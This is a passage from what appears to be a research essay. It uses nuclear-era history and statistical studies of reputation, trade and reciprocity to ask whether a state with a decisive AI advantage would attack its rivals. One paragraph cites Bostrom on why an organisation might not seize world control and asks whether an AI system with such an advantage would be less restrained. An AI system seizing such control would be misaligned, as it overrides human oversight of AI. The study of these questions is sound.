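Expected harm mattered more as American forces grew. It dominates Kaysen's figures, and it mattered even in the case of China. Robert Johnson thought China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and the president was determined to avoid a wider war as the conflict in Vietnam grew.

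Allies gave the United States reasons both to hold back and to attack. Western Europe was the main target open to Soviet retaliation in the 1940s, and it was still exposed in 1961. Kaysen's plan that year left 25 aim points, at the missile sites threatening Europe, for a later wave of strikes. The plan protected America first, and Kaysen hoped that a threat to Soviet cities would protect everyone else. Taiwan and the American ambassador to India both pressed Washington to attack China.

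There is less evidence that domestic opinion decided anything. Anderson's dismissal shows that open talk of preventive war embarrassed the government. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace, which gave him another reason to wait, but Burr and Richelson say it is impossible to judge how much this mattered. He still approved the approach to Moscow in the middle of the campaign. Public debate was also divided, since a leading columnist had urged the destruction of China's nuclear sites the year before.

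Moral objections to preventive war appear in documents from NSC-68 to the 1957 Gaither Report on American defence, which explicitly rejected such a war, according to *Containing the Atom*, an article on Nitze. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a "nuclear taboo" developed after 1945, a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself and not just dangerous. The China case offers some support for this. When the Joint Chiefs found in December 1963 that a conventional attack would need too many flights, they proposed studying a nuclear one, and Burr and Richelson have no doubt that civilian leaders ignored the idea.

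But moral discomfort could also make an attack easier to contemplate. Kaysen wrote his study because he was appalled by SIOP-62, and the result was a plan for a first strike that a president might have been willing to order. A taboo against mass killing would be a weaker restraint on a state that could use AI to disarm its rivals with few deaths. A taboo against nuclear weapons would also restrain it less if the attack used none.

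Concern for reputation is clearest in the papers on China. The Joint Chiefs warned that the United States would struggle to justify an attack to international opinion, and Robert Johnson expected critics to accuse it of racism and of refusing to accept China as a great power. Both thought that Soviet agreement or Chinese aggression would reduce the damage to America's reputation. A public promise was less of a restraint. Bacevich recalls in *Tailors to the Emperor* that Kennedy declared in June 1963 that the United States would never start a war. Seven weeks later, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack on China's nuclear sites.

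Limited capability and the expected losses from war restrained the United States in every episode, so the record cannot show whether morality or reputation would have been enough without them. Officials do seem to have paid more attention to reputation when the potential target was weaker. China had no bomb for them to fear, so they spent more of their time on what other countries would think.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists five reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage to take control of the world. It might have limited aims. It might follow rules that forbid some acts that would benefit it. It might be unsure of its position, its members might fail to act together, or a takeover might require too much sacrifice. He offers the list partly to ask whether an AI system with the same advantage would be less restrained.

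All five restraints appear in the American record, but uncertainty and cost have the best support. Limited aims come next. Trachtenberg argues that the United States would have welcomed a free Eastern Europe but had no intention of risking war for it. Failure to act together also played a part, because the men who wanted to exploit the lead had left office by the time it was large. The evidence for firm rules is mixed, since leaders often said that America does not strike first but kept asking for plans to do so.

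Better intelligence and cheaper weapons would weaken the two best-supported reasons. Aims would stay limited if people still made the decisions and wanted roughly what they want now.

### What the lead changed

The United States gained less influence from its nuclear advantage than the size of that advantage might suggest. The advantage did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. Truman sent heavy bombers to Britain during the blockade, though none of them could carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. American officials concluded that a mixture of restraint and resolve had worked, but the airlift that kept the city supplied explains the outcome at least as well.

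In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs, and North Korea invaded the South anyway. China, which had no nuclear weapons, entered the war that autumn and drove American forces back. In 1953 Eisenhower's government hinted that it might use nuclear weapons, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. But Stalin had died in March and both sides were tired of the war, so the timing is only weak evidence that the threat worked.

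Khrushchev's retreat over Berlin in 1961 looks like better evidence that nuclear superiority gave the United States leverage, though the role of superiority is uncertain. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, so the retreat could not have been caused by the speech that Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave on 21 October. Gilpatric described American nuclear strength and hinted that the United States knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Burr thinks Khrushchev had realised that the West would not comply, and that he was uneasy about the danger of war. The nuclear balance may have contributed to that unease, but it did not keep him from building the Berlin Wall in August.

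American threats also gave other countries a reason to arm. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima. Mao Zedong authorised China's programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. Burr and Richelson report that another crisis in 1958 and the American nuclear weapons on Taiwan strengthened his belief that the decision was right.

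### How far the comparison holds

The American record is evidence against the idea that a state will automatically exploit any great lead. Circumstances favoured exploitation. The weapon had been proved in war, and the leaders who held it had recently burned dozens of Japanese cities. They regarded the Soviet Union as a mortal enemy that would soon have bombs of its own. Before 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, whereas China and Russia today have many. Some officials wanted to exploit the lead while it lasted, but three presidents declined.

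This history is much weaker evidence about a state with a true decisive advantage, because the United States never had one. The advantage that Aschenbrenner imagines would have to be extraordinarily reliable. In an 80,000 Hours interview about AI and deterrence, Sam Winter-Levy points out that a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Kaysen worried about a few megatons, and an attacker today would have to worry about a much larger force.

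The United States is also the only country to have held a nuclear monopoly, and it was a democracy largely satisfied with its place in the world. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly.

The Soviet Union's behaviour matters as much for the argument about AI, which implies that a rival in its position would have attacked before the American lead became decisive. The Soviet Union spied on the American project and copied the bomb, but it did not attack. It had little ability to reach the United States, its army in Europe gave it some protection, and it could expect to catch up within a few years. A government that fell behind in an intelligence explosion could strike the leader's territory from the start, and it might not believe it had years to catch up.

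## Mutual vulnerability between the superpowers, 1962–1991

Kaysen's plan of 1961 depended on the Soviet Union having few long-range missiles, most of them slow to launch. By the end of the 1960s neither superpower could count on disarming the other, and both governments spent the next two decades trying to escape this mutual vulnerability. Their efforts are the closest historical parallel to an AI race that threatens nuclear deterrence, because each government had to decide how to respond to technology that might one day let the other disarm it.

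### How retaliation became secure

A state that has nuclear weapons may still be unable to retaliate with them. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's warning that a bomber force needed its planes, weapons, refuelling, bases, communications and attack routes all to work. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all six would work only 53 per cent of the time.

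Both sides improved those odds by hiding their weapons, protecting them and keeping them ready. The United States sent its first nuclear missile submarine on patrol in 1960 and began placing Minuteman missiles in underground silos in 1962. The Soviet Union built many more silos, hardened them against blast, and cut its launch time in a crisis from hours to minutes. Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013), writing for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argue that the American mix of bombers, land missiles and submarines grew out of competition between the armed services, and that the case for a secure second strike came afterwards.

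By 1968 the American Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, considered American forces sufficient if, after absorbing a Soviet attack, they could still kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He saw little point in trying to protect the United States from a similar fate, because the Soviet Union could offset any protection by adding missiles.

A Soviet Defence Ministry study the same year found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. That finding appears in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, from the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets secret records released. Milne (2017) finds that the basis for a lasting balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but that both governments resisted the idea that their vulnerability was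 inescapable.

### Fear and reputation in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The United States still had a large nuclear lead, but American cities were already at risk. President Kennedy secretly recorded his advisers' meetings, so historians can hear what worried them.

The Joint Chiefs thought the missiles would change the military balance substantially, while McNamara thought they would not change it at all. He still held that view in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert McNamara, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), but he called the deployment "a politically unacceptable move".

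On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy reasoned largely about reputation. He had publicly warned Moscow in September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. He told his advisers that he should perhaps have said the United States did not care, but that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. Reputation was therefore a reason to confront a nuclear power, and it also affected how he did so. Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, note that the State Department was to study how to act promptly without surprising the allies and perhaps losing their support. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor.

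Fear of nuclear war mattered more in the choice between an air strike and a blockade. On 19 October the Joint Chiefs pressed for an attack. *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Naftali, Zelikow and May, 2001) records one of them, Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, calling a blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Kennedy ordered the blockade. He worried that the Soviet Union would answer an attack on Cuba by taking West Berlin, which would leave him little choice but to use nuclear weapons.

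The settlement makes it easier to separate the two motives. The introduction to Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962* explains that Kennedy publicly agreed not to attack Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He gave up the Jupiters out of fear of war, and wanted this kept secret out of concern for reputation. Khrushchev accepted the secrecy, although it made him look like the loser. He also rejected Fidel Castro's advice to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba.

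Both leaders had accepted some risk of nuclear war over a shift in power. Khrushchev sent the missiles partly to protect Cuba and partly to narrow the American lead. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. Rendall and colleagues are therefore right to treat the crisis as a warning about AI. But Kennedy accepted that risk by imposing a blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down, rather than by attacking the missiles. A rival frightened by an AI project might likewise start with demands and pressure.

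### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence system around Moscow. American planners feared that a larger version would weaken their ability to retaliate. The United States responded by fitting its missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target, to overwhelm the defence.

Even a modest missile shield can be alarming because it works much better against retaliation weakened by a first strike than against a full attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If the country launches all its warheads, the interceptors stop about 80, or 8 per cent, and 920 get through. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of the warheads, only 50 are left to launch. The enemy can then fire two interceptors at each, which stops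 about 96 per cent of them and lets about two through.

In 1967, McNamara made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who saw nothing wrong with weapons that only protected people. Five years later, however, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each. They reduced the limit to one site per country in 1974.

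The conditions for an agreement were unusually good. Adding enough warheads to defeat a missile shield would cost less than building the shield, so neither side expected to win a race. A nationwide defence also needed huge radars that took years to build and were visible to satellites. In Fearon's terms, cheating would have shifted power slowly and visibly, giving the other side time to respond.

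The countermeasure also caused trouble later, because a missile carrying several accurate warheads could threaten several silos. Soviet modernisation in the 1970s persuaded many Americans that their own silos would soon be exposed to a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the large American build-up that followed as mainly a reaction to the Soviet programme, though Podvig thinks the danger was imaginary.

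### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

American attempts to find hidden Soviet weapons were harder for Moscow to judge, because most of the work was secret. Early Soviet missile submarines had to enter the Atlantic to get within range of the United States. On the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had laid underwater microphones at a depth where sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones gave a rough position, and quiet American submarines then followed the Soviet ones, sometimes for a whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were trailing.

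The Soviet Union responded by fitting new submarines with missiles that could reach America from waters near home, where its navy could protect the submarines. A spy ring inside the US Navy helped the Soviets understand the threat. The Americans adapted with towed listening equipment and portable sensors. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, felt "very comfortable" that his forces could do something serious to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

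Mobile missiles set off a similar contest. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a long-range missile carried on a truck. That July President Ronald Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons, with the goal of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. Analysts could intercept radio messages between the missile and its support vehicles, and satellite pictures showed which roads could bear a launcher weighing more than 100 tons. Engineers also began work on a stealthy drone to follow the missiles continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready.

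Long and Green conclude that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed, but they take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. Even meeting the official goal for mobile missiles would have left up to half of them intact, and finding a submarine in peacetime is easier than sinking every one before any can fire. AI-aided tracking could change the odds of a successful first strike, but the Cold War effort never came close to demonstrating a decisive strategic advantage.

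In a companion article, "The MAD Who Wasn't There", Green and Long (2017) argued that Soviet leaders took seriously the threat these American capabilities posed to their ability to retaliate. In response, Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders even if an attack had killed the leadership.

Scholars disagree about what this competition shows about deterrence. Many theorists had argued that secure retaliation makes nuclear competition pointless. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, objects that the superpowers went on competing, and thinks that Washington wanted military advantages it could turn into bargaining leverage. The Arms Control Association's review of the book answers that people may seek dominance and still be unable to escape deterrence, and adds that Green accepts that the Cold War ended without a major war. Both points can be true, since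 mutual vulnerability did not stop the superpowers from seeking an advantage, but neither dared to attack the other while it lasted.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan announced a program, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to research a shield against nuclear missiles. He wrote in his diary that it might take 20 years or more.

Soviet planners considered SDI together with two accurate new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5. According to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020), Warsaw Pact leaders feared that these missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons and that the SDI shield would stop the rest. This was the same danger as in the invented example above, on a much larger scale.

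The Soviet government built and planned countermeasures, including decoys, extra warheads and missiles that would be exposed for less time after launch. Its scientists advised that these would cost far less than SDI. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, also tried to limit SDI through negotiation. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he offered enormous cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused but promised to share the finished technology. Gorbachev did not believe him, and said the Americans would not even share milking machines.

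That exchange is an early case of the commitment problem that Delaney and Patell and Guest see in superintelligence. Reagan seems to have been sincere, but he could not bind whoever was president when the shield was ready. Gorbachev could disbelieve him at little risk because SDI was decades from working and the Soviet Union had cheap ways to defeat it. He soon dropped the demand, and in 1987 the two leaders agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles.

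*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used its talks with the Soviet Union on long-range weapons to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but they meant different things by it, and the START I treaty of 1991 reflected the American version. In Fearon's model, a declining state accepts such terms when power shifts slowly enough.

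### How alarmed was Moscow in 1983?

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Its main phase ran from 7 to 11 November 1983, after a very bad year for superpower relations. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed these could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

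The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) shows that Soviet fear of a surprise attack dated back to at least 1981. Andropov, who then ran the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. Agents on the resulting project, RYaN, were asked to watch for signs such as unusual activity at blood banks. After Able Archer, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote that NATO exercises were getting harder to distinguish from real preparations for aggression.

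Some Soviet forces also reacted. In a report published by the National Security Archive (2025), Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, wrote that a Soviet air army had gone on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had chosen not to raise the American alert level in response. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

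Miles searched East German, Czechoslovak and other Warsaw Pact records and found no evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack in November 1983 or considered striking first. RYaN was still a research project, and its staff did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 November and discussed only domestic business.

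The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that the tension was real. Both quote the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Miles for his denial that Soviet leaders expected a surprise attack and the Archive for his view that Andropov was probably an exception. Miles has the better case about the Politburo, although many Russian files remain closed. His evidence is less reassuring about air force commanders in Germany and Poland, who might have escalated if Perroots had matched their alert.

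In July 1981, Andropov told the head of East German intelligence that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He said they wanted enough superiority to "check" the Soviet Union and then declare checkmate without fighting. A state might fear something similar from a rival with a decisive advantage in AI. Andropov responded with more spying, more missiles and a propaganda campaign against the American Pershing missiles.

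Soviet planning still included a pre-emptive strike. A CIA study of Warsaw Pact military writings, which the National Security Archive released in 2025, found a strong bias towards pre-empting on a massive scale if NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons. The Pershings added to the incentive to pre-empt. The technology therefore seems to have raised the risk of war in a crisis more than the risk that Moscow would start a preventive war in peacetime.

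### Little trade, and then little opposition

The Cold War offers much less evidence about trade as a restraint. Statistical studies have found that the two superpowers often answered each other's moves in kind, but the two countries had few commercial ties to lose. From 1962 to 1991, trade between them rarely exceeded about 1 per cent of America's total. When President Jimmy Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, Moscow bought from Argentina and other suppliers and kept its troops there. The United States and China depend on each other far more today, so the Cold War cannot show whether commerce would restrain them.

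The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without an equal. It used that position against much weaker states, bombing Serbia in 1999 and invading Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. It did not attack Russia, even though Russia's conventional forces and warning systems had decayed. Long and Green cite the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who judged that an American first strike on Russia or China would very likely succeed.

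Russia's surviving weapons may have deterred the United States from attacking it, but Washington also had no wish to conquer Russia and spent money helping it to secure its warheads. The case therefore does not show how much of this restraint came from deterrence and how much from limited aims. It does show that a leading state can ignore a nuclear rival's objections without attacking it, as the United States did when it brought former Soviet allies into NATO and when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

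Russia responded in 2018, when President Vladimir Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could both avoid missile defences. Russia already had over 1,500 deployed strategic warheads. In *Red Glare*, Long (2018) traces part of the reason it wanted the new weapons to the Second World War. A state that remembers a devastating surprise attack may want far more insurance than its rival thinks reasonable.

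### How much was luck?

The superpowers avoided war for the 29 years after the Cuban crisis, but that may have been luck. If the risk of nuclear war had been 2 per cent a year, they would have had a 56 per cent chance of avoiding it for the whole period. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been 23 per cent, and at about 10 per cent, one in twenty. The absence of war is therefore good evidence that the annual risk was below 10 per cent, but not that it was tiny.

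Several incidents support the pessimists. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its exhausted captain wanted to prepare the weapon until another officer calmed him. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American screens show a Soviet missile attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported a mass launch from the United States. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that Perroots acted on instinct, without informed guidance.

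Defenders of deterrence can reply that people caught these errors partly because the system gave them ways to do so. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) explains that duty officers at the lower-level American warning centres could compare the central command's analysis, shown on one display, with data straight from some of the sensors, shown on another. At any sign of a threat, the four centres held a conference call. In the Soviet case, the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm at once, and the General Staff agreed with him. Miles takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not seriously expect an attack.

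This reply is strongest for false alarms in ordinary times, when a surprise attack seems absurd. In a crisis, officers would have more reason to believe a warning. Nuclear weapons may also have caused some of the crises they helped to contain. The Texas National Security Review's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* suggests that without nuclear weapons there would probably have been no Berlin crisis in the late 1950s and early 1960s, because the United States could hardly have guaranteed the security of a city so deep in hostile territory.

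Luck better explains why the superpowers avoided accidental war than why neither deliberately attacked the other. Kennedy and Khrushchev both rejected advice to strike, and Soviet leaders faced SDI, the Pershing missiles and the hunt for their submarines without choosing war. The leaders made these choices over many years and with time to think. They also had working weapons to fall back on and could reasonably hope that countermeasures would keep those weapons effective.

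## Statistical studies of reputation, trade, reciprocity and nuclear weapons

The Cold War was a single rivalry, so it is hard to tell which restraint kept the peace and how much luck helped. Political scientists have tried to separate the effects of the restraints by comparing many pairs of countries over many years. Their usual unit of observation is the pair-year, such as France and Germany in 1905. For each pair-year, they record whether there was a militarised dispute, meaning that one country threatened, displayed or used force against the other.

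If reputation or trade turned out to restrain ordinary states very little, advanced AI would change little among great powers by removing that restraint.

### Does anyone remember who backed down?

Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped American strategy in the Cold War, thought that a state's conduct in one crisis would affect what rivals expected of it in very different ones. "Face is one of the few things worth fighting over," he wrote in 1966 (quoted by Keren Yarhi-Milo in Foreign Affairs, 2024). American presidents sent troops to Korea and Vietnam partly to protect their country's reputation.

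Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and international politics*, studied three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina, and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that people tend to attribute unwelcome behaviour to character and welcome behaviour to circumstances. Opponents welcome a rival's retreat, so they attribute it to circumstances and do not expect the rival to back down next time.

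Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) by studying how officials judged whether threats were serious. He examined records of German decisions in 1938–39, and of American and British decisions over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), he found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. Hitler did say in 1939, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich." But according to The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'*, Press points out that much of the reasoning by Hitler and his generals was about military strength.

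The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats over Berlin and then backed down. Yet Press found in his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, that American and British officials took Soviet threats more seriously in 1962 than in 1958, as he would expect if they were judging them by Soviet power and interests and ignoring the broken threats.

The same officials worried constantly about their own reputations. This matters for the argument about AI because a state that believes others will remember a broken promise has a reason to keep it, even if the belief is wrong. Press's evidence therefore weakens the claim that reputations form easily, but does much less to weaken the claim that concern for reputation restrains leaders.

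*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that Mercer and Press were wrong to look for reputation's effects in the records of crises. By the time a crisis starts, officials have already used a rival's past behavior to judge how much it cares about the issue, so they don't need to mention that behavior again. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colony. A historian who read only the documents from the crisis that followed would find almost no trace of that reasoning.

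The study examined when disputes begin, using a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. A country got a bad mark if it gave in without using force, and the mark faded over ten years. The main estimates control for relative strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how often the country got into disputes of any kind.

| Comparison | Estimated difference in the yearly chance of a new challenge |
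|---|---|
| Gave in last year, against not giving in for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it gave in to | About 60% higher |
| Gave in over territory last year (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |

These ratios apply to a small risk, because disputes are rare. If a country ordinarily had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of being challenged by a particular state, giving in would raise it to a little over 2 in 1,000. Sharing a border made far more difference. A government may give in because of a weakness the data don't measure, and that weakness could attract the next challenger even if nobody remembered the first dispute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly address this by comparing each pair of countries with itself over time, and they still find that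 giving in is linked to later challenges. This rules out lasting weaknesses as the explanation, but not temporary ones such as a political crisis at home.

A critic writing in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's reputation probably influences its adversaries, but only if "reputation" means just its record of past behaviour. That definition seems only partly right to me, but it hardly affects the practical lesson, because a leader deciding whether to give in cares about the next challenge, not what scholars call its cause.

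Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, reviewed the newer books and saw progress towards a consensus that reputation matters, with a clearer idea of when. They thought scholars still paid too little attention to the psychology of the people who judge it. Casler (2025), in *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making*, later tested part of this on more than 250 American national security officials. Diplomats took reputation into account in their advice, while military officials looked at available forces, so Press and his critics may each be right about some officials.

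### The wrong kind of reputation

Jervis and his co-authors also complained that scholars had concentrated on reputation for resolve, meaning willingness to fight, and neglected other kinds. Wanting a reputation for resolve can make a state more aggressive. If reputation restrained a leading AI power, it would be through the fear of becoming known as a bully or a promise-breaker.

There is some evidence that this sort of reputation matters too. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in War on the Rocks, cite research showing that countries that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms. But Takei, who studies promises of peace, notes that there is still little research on whether breaking such a promise damages a state's reputation.

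The most relevant experiment is in Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), which asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute in which China made demands of the United States. The experiment varied China's power and its record of restraint. Greater power made China's threats more believable but made its promises to stop at those demands less believable. A record of restraint made the promises more believable. The respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, so the experiment does not show how much a frightened government would rely on such a record.

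If governments reason in the same way, they would trust a state's promises less as it approached a decisive strategic advantage. Its record might not reassure them much either. Muammar Gaddafi sought American assurances before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and the United States joined a military intervention against his government in 2011.

Researchers have used the war in Ukraine to test whether reputation carries over from one rivalry to another. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, ran an experiment in China in March 2022. Describing the American response to the invasion as weak lowered people's opinion of American resolve but did not change their attitudes to Taiwan. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, surveyed about 7,200 people in 2022 and 2023. The invasion slightly raised Chinese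 support for using force, including against Taiwan, and news of Western military aid to Ukraine reduced that effect. Both studies measured public opinion, which may have little influence on the decisions of China's leaders.

### Does trade keep the peace?

John Oneal and Bruce Russett made the best-known statistical case that trade reduces conflict in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997). They studied nearly 21,000 pair-years between 1950 and 1985, including only pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power. They measured each country's dependence as its trade with the other as a share of its GDP, and used the lower figure, because the less dependent country was freer to start a fight. Pairs that traded more had fewer disputes.

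The estimated effect of trade depends heavily on the method. Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker reanalysed the data in *Taking Time Seriously* (1998). In an ordinary model, an extra percentage point of GDP in trade was associated with about half the odds of a dispute. But peaceful years tend to follow peaceful years, whatever the cause. Once they allowed for how long each pair of countries had been at peace, the reduction in the odds fell to about 12 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Oneal and Russett later made the same kind of correction with longer runs of data and still found that trade reduced conflict.

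Katherine Barbieri (1996) found nearly the opposite in *Economic Interdependence*. In her data, which covered 1870 to 1938, the pairs of countries with the most extensive economic ties were more likely to have militarised disputes, though trade made little difference to whether they went to war. Part of the disagreement arises because she measured dependence on a partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as a share of GDP. If a country with a GDP of 1,000 has total trade of 10, 8 of it with one neighbour, its dependence on that neighbour is 80 per cent on Barbieri's measure and 0.8 per cent on Oneal and Russett's.

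A further difficulty is that conflict also affects trade. Merchants avoid countries that might soon be at war with their own, so peace could increase trade even if trade did not make peace more likely. When Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated both effects together in *Trade Still Follows the Flag*, they found that conflict reduced trade, but trade no longer reduced conflict.

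Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010). The three argued that earlier models had not allowed properly for size and distance, since large countries and close neighbours trade more and also quarrel more. When they corrected for this, they again found that trade reduced conflict. They also argued that if fighting destroys trade, a leader who ignored that loss would be acting irrationally. Keshk and his colleagues answered the same year that there was strong evidence that conflict affects trade, but still only weak and inconsistent evidence that trade affects conflict.

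Trade probably restrains states somewhat, but the effect is unlikely to be large, because it appears or disappears depending on which control variables are used. Hegre and his colleagues reason soundly that war means losing trade, but that loss could still be small compared with war's other losses.

### Expected trade in 1914 and 1941

Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) that these studies measure the wrong thing, because it is the trade a state expects in future that restrains it. A country that depends on foreign oil and expects to go on buying it has a strong reason to keep the peace. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to seize the oil while it can.

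Suppose, for example, that a country would gain 10 points from open trade, lose 10 if it were cut off, and lose 2 on average from a war. It prefers peace as long as it sees more than a 40 per cent chance that trade will stay open. If it depended more on imports, so that it would lose 30 if cut off, that chance would have to be more than 70 per cent. Greater dependence therefore makes the country more likely to choose war when it is pessimistic about future trade, even though the current volume of trade is the same.

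In 1914 Britain was Germany's largest export market, yet the two countries went to war, which is a problem for the simple claim that trade prevents war. Copeland replies that German leaders feared exclusion from markets and raw materials controlled by rival empires, and thought Russia's growth would make their position worse. But German exports had been growing fast, and fear of Russian rearmament explains Germany's readiness to fight that summer at least as well. In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend the link between trade and peace differently, arguing that the war started in the east, among powers with weaker economic ties, and that alliances then drew in the closely linked economies of Western Europe.

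Japan in 1941 fits Copeland's theory much better. The United States supplied about four-fifths of its oil. Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, it froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the oil. The Japanese navy had at most two years' supply in storage. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and then seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

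But the embargo was itself a response to Japanese expansion, and Japan had launched its full-scale war in China in 1937, while American oil was still flowing. Copeland traces that earlier expansion to the closing of world markets during the Depression, which is plausible but harder to prove. Japan's military prospects were also getting worse, because Congress had approved an enormous naval building programme in 1940. Fearon's model of preventive war would predict an attack for that reason alone.

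If Copeland is right, AI could weaken trade's restraint on war before any state had a decisive advantage. The state leading in AI might expect to need fewer imports, and its rivals might expect it to stop selling them what they needed. In the example, war would look better to a rival once its confidence in open trade fell from 80 per cent to just under 70 per cent.

### Answering in kind

Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied tit-for-tat among great powers in *Three-Way Street* (1990). They used news-based records of American, Soviet and Chinese actions towards one another since the late 1940s, and scored each action by how friendly or hostile it was. They then tested whether one country's past behaviour helped to predict another's, after allowing for the second country's own past behaviour. For example, if Soviet behaviour last month helps to predict American behaviour this month, that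 is evidence of reciprocity.

In data drawn from news reports, the three powers showed considerable reciprocity. They tended to answer cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility, although each also tended to continue its earlier behavior. This is better evidence about great powers than the trade studies offer, because it concerns three of them directly. However, news reports miss secret diplomacy and covert action, and two governments reacting to the same outside event can appear to be reacting to each other.

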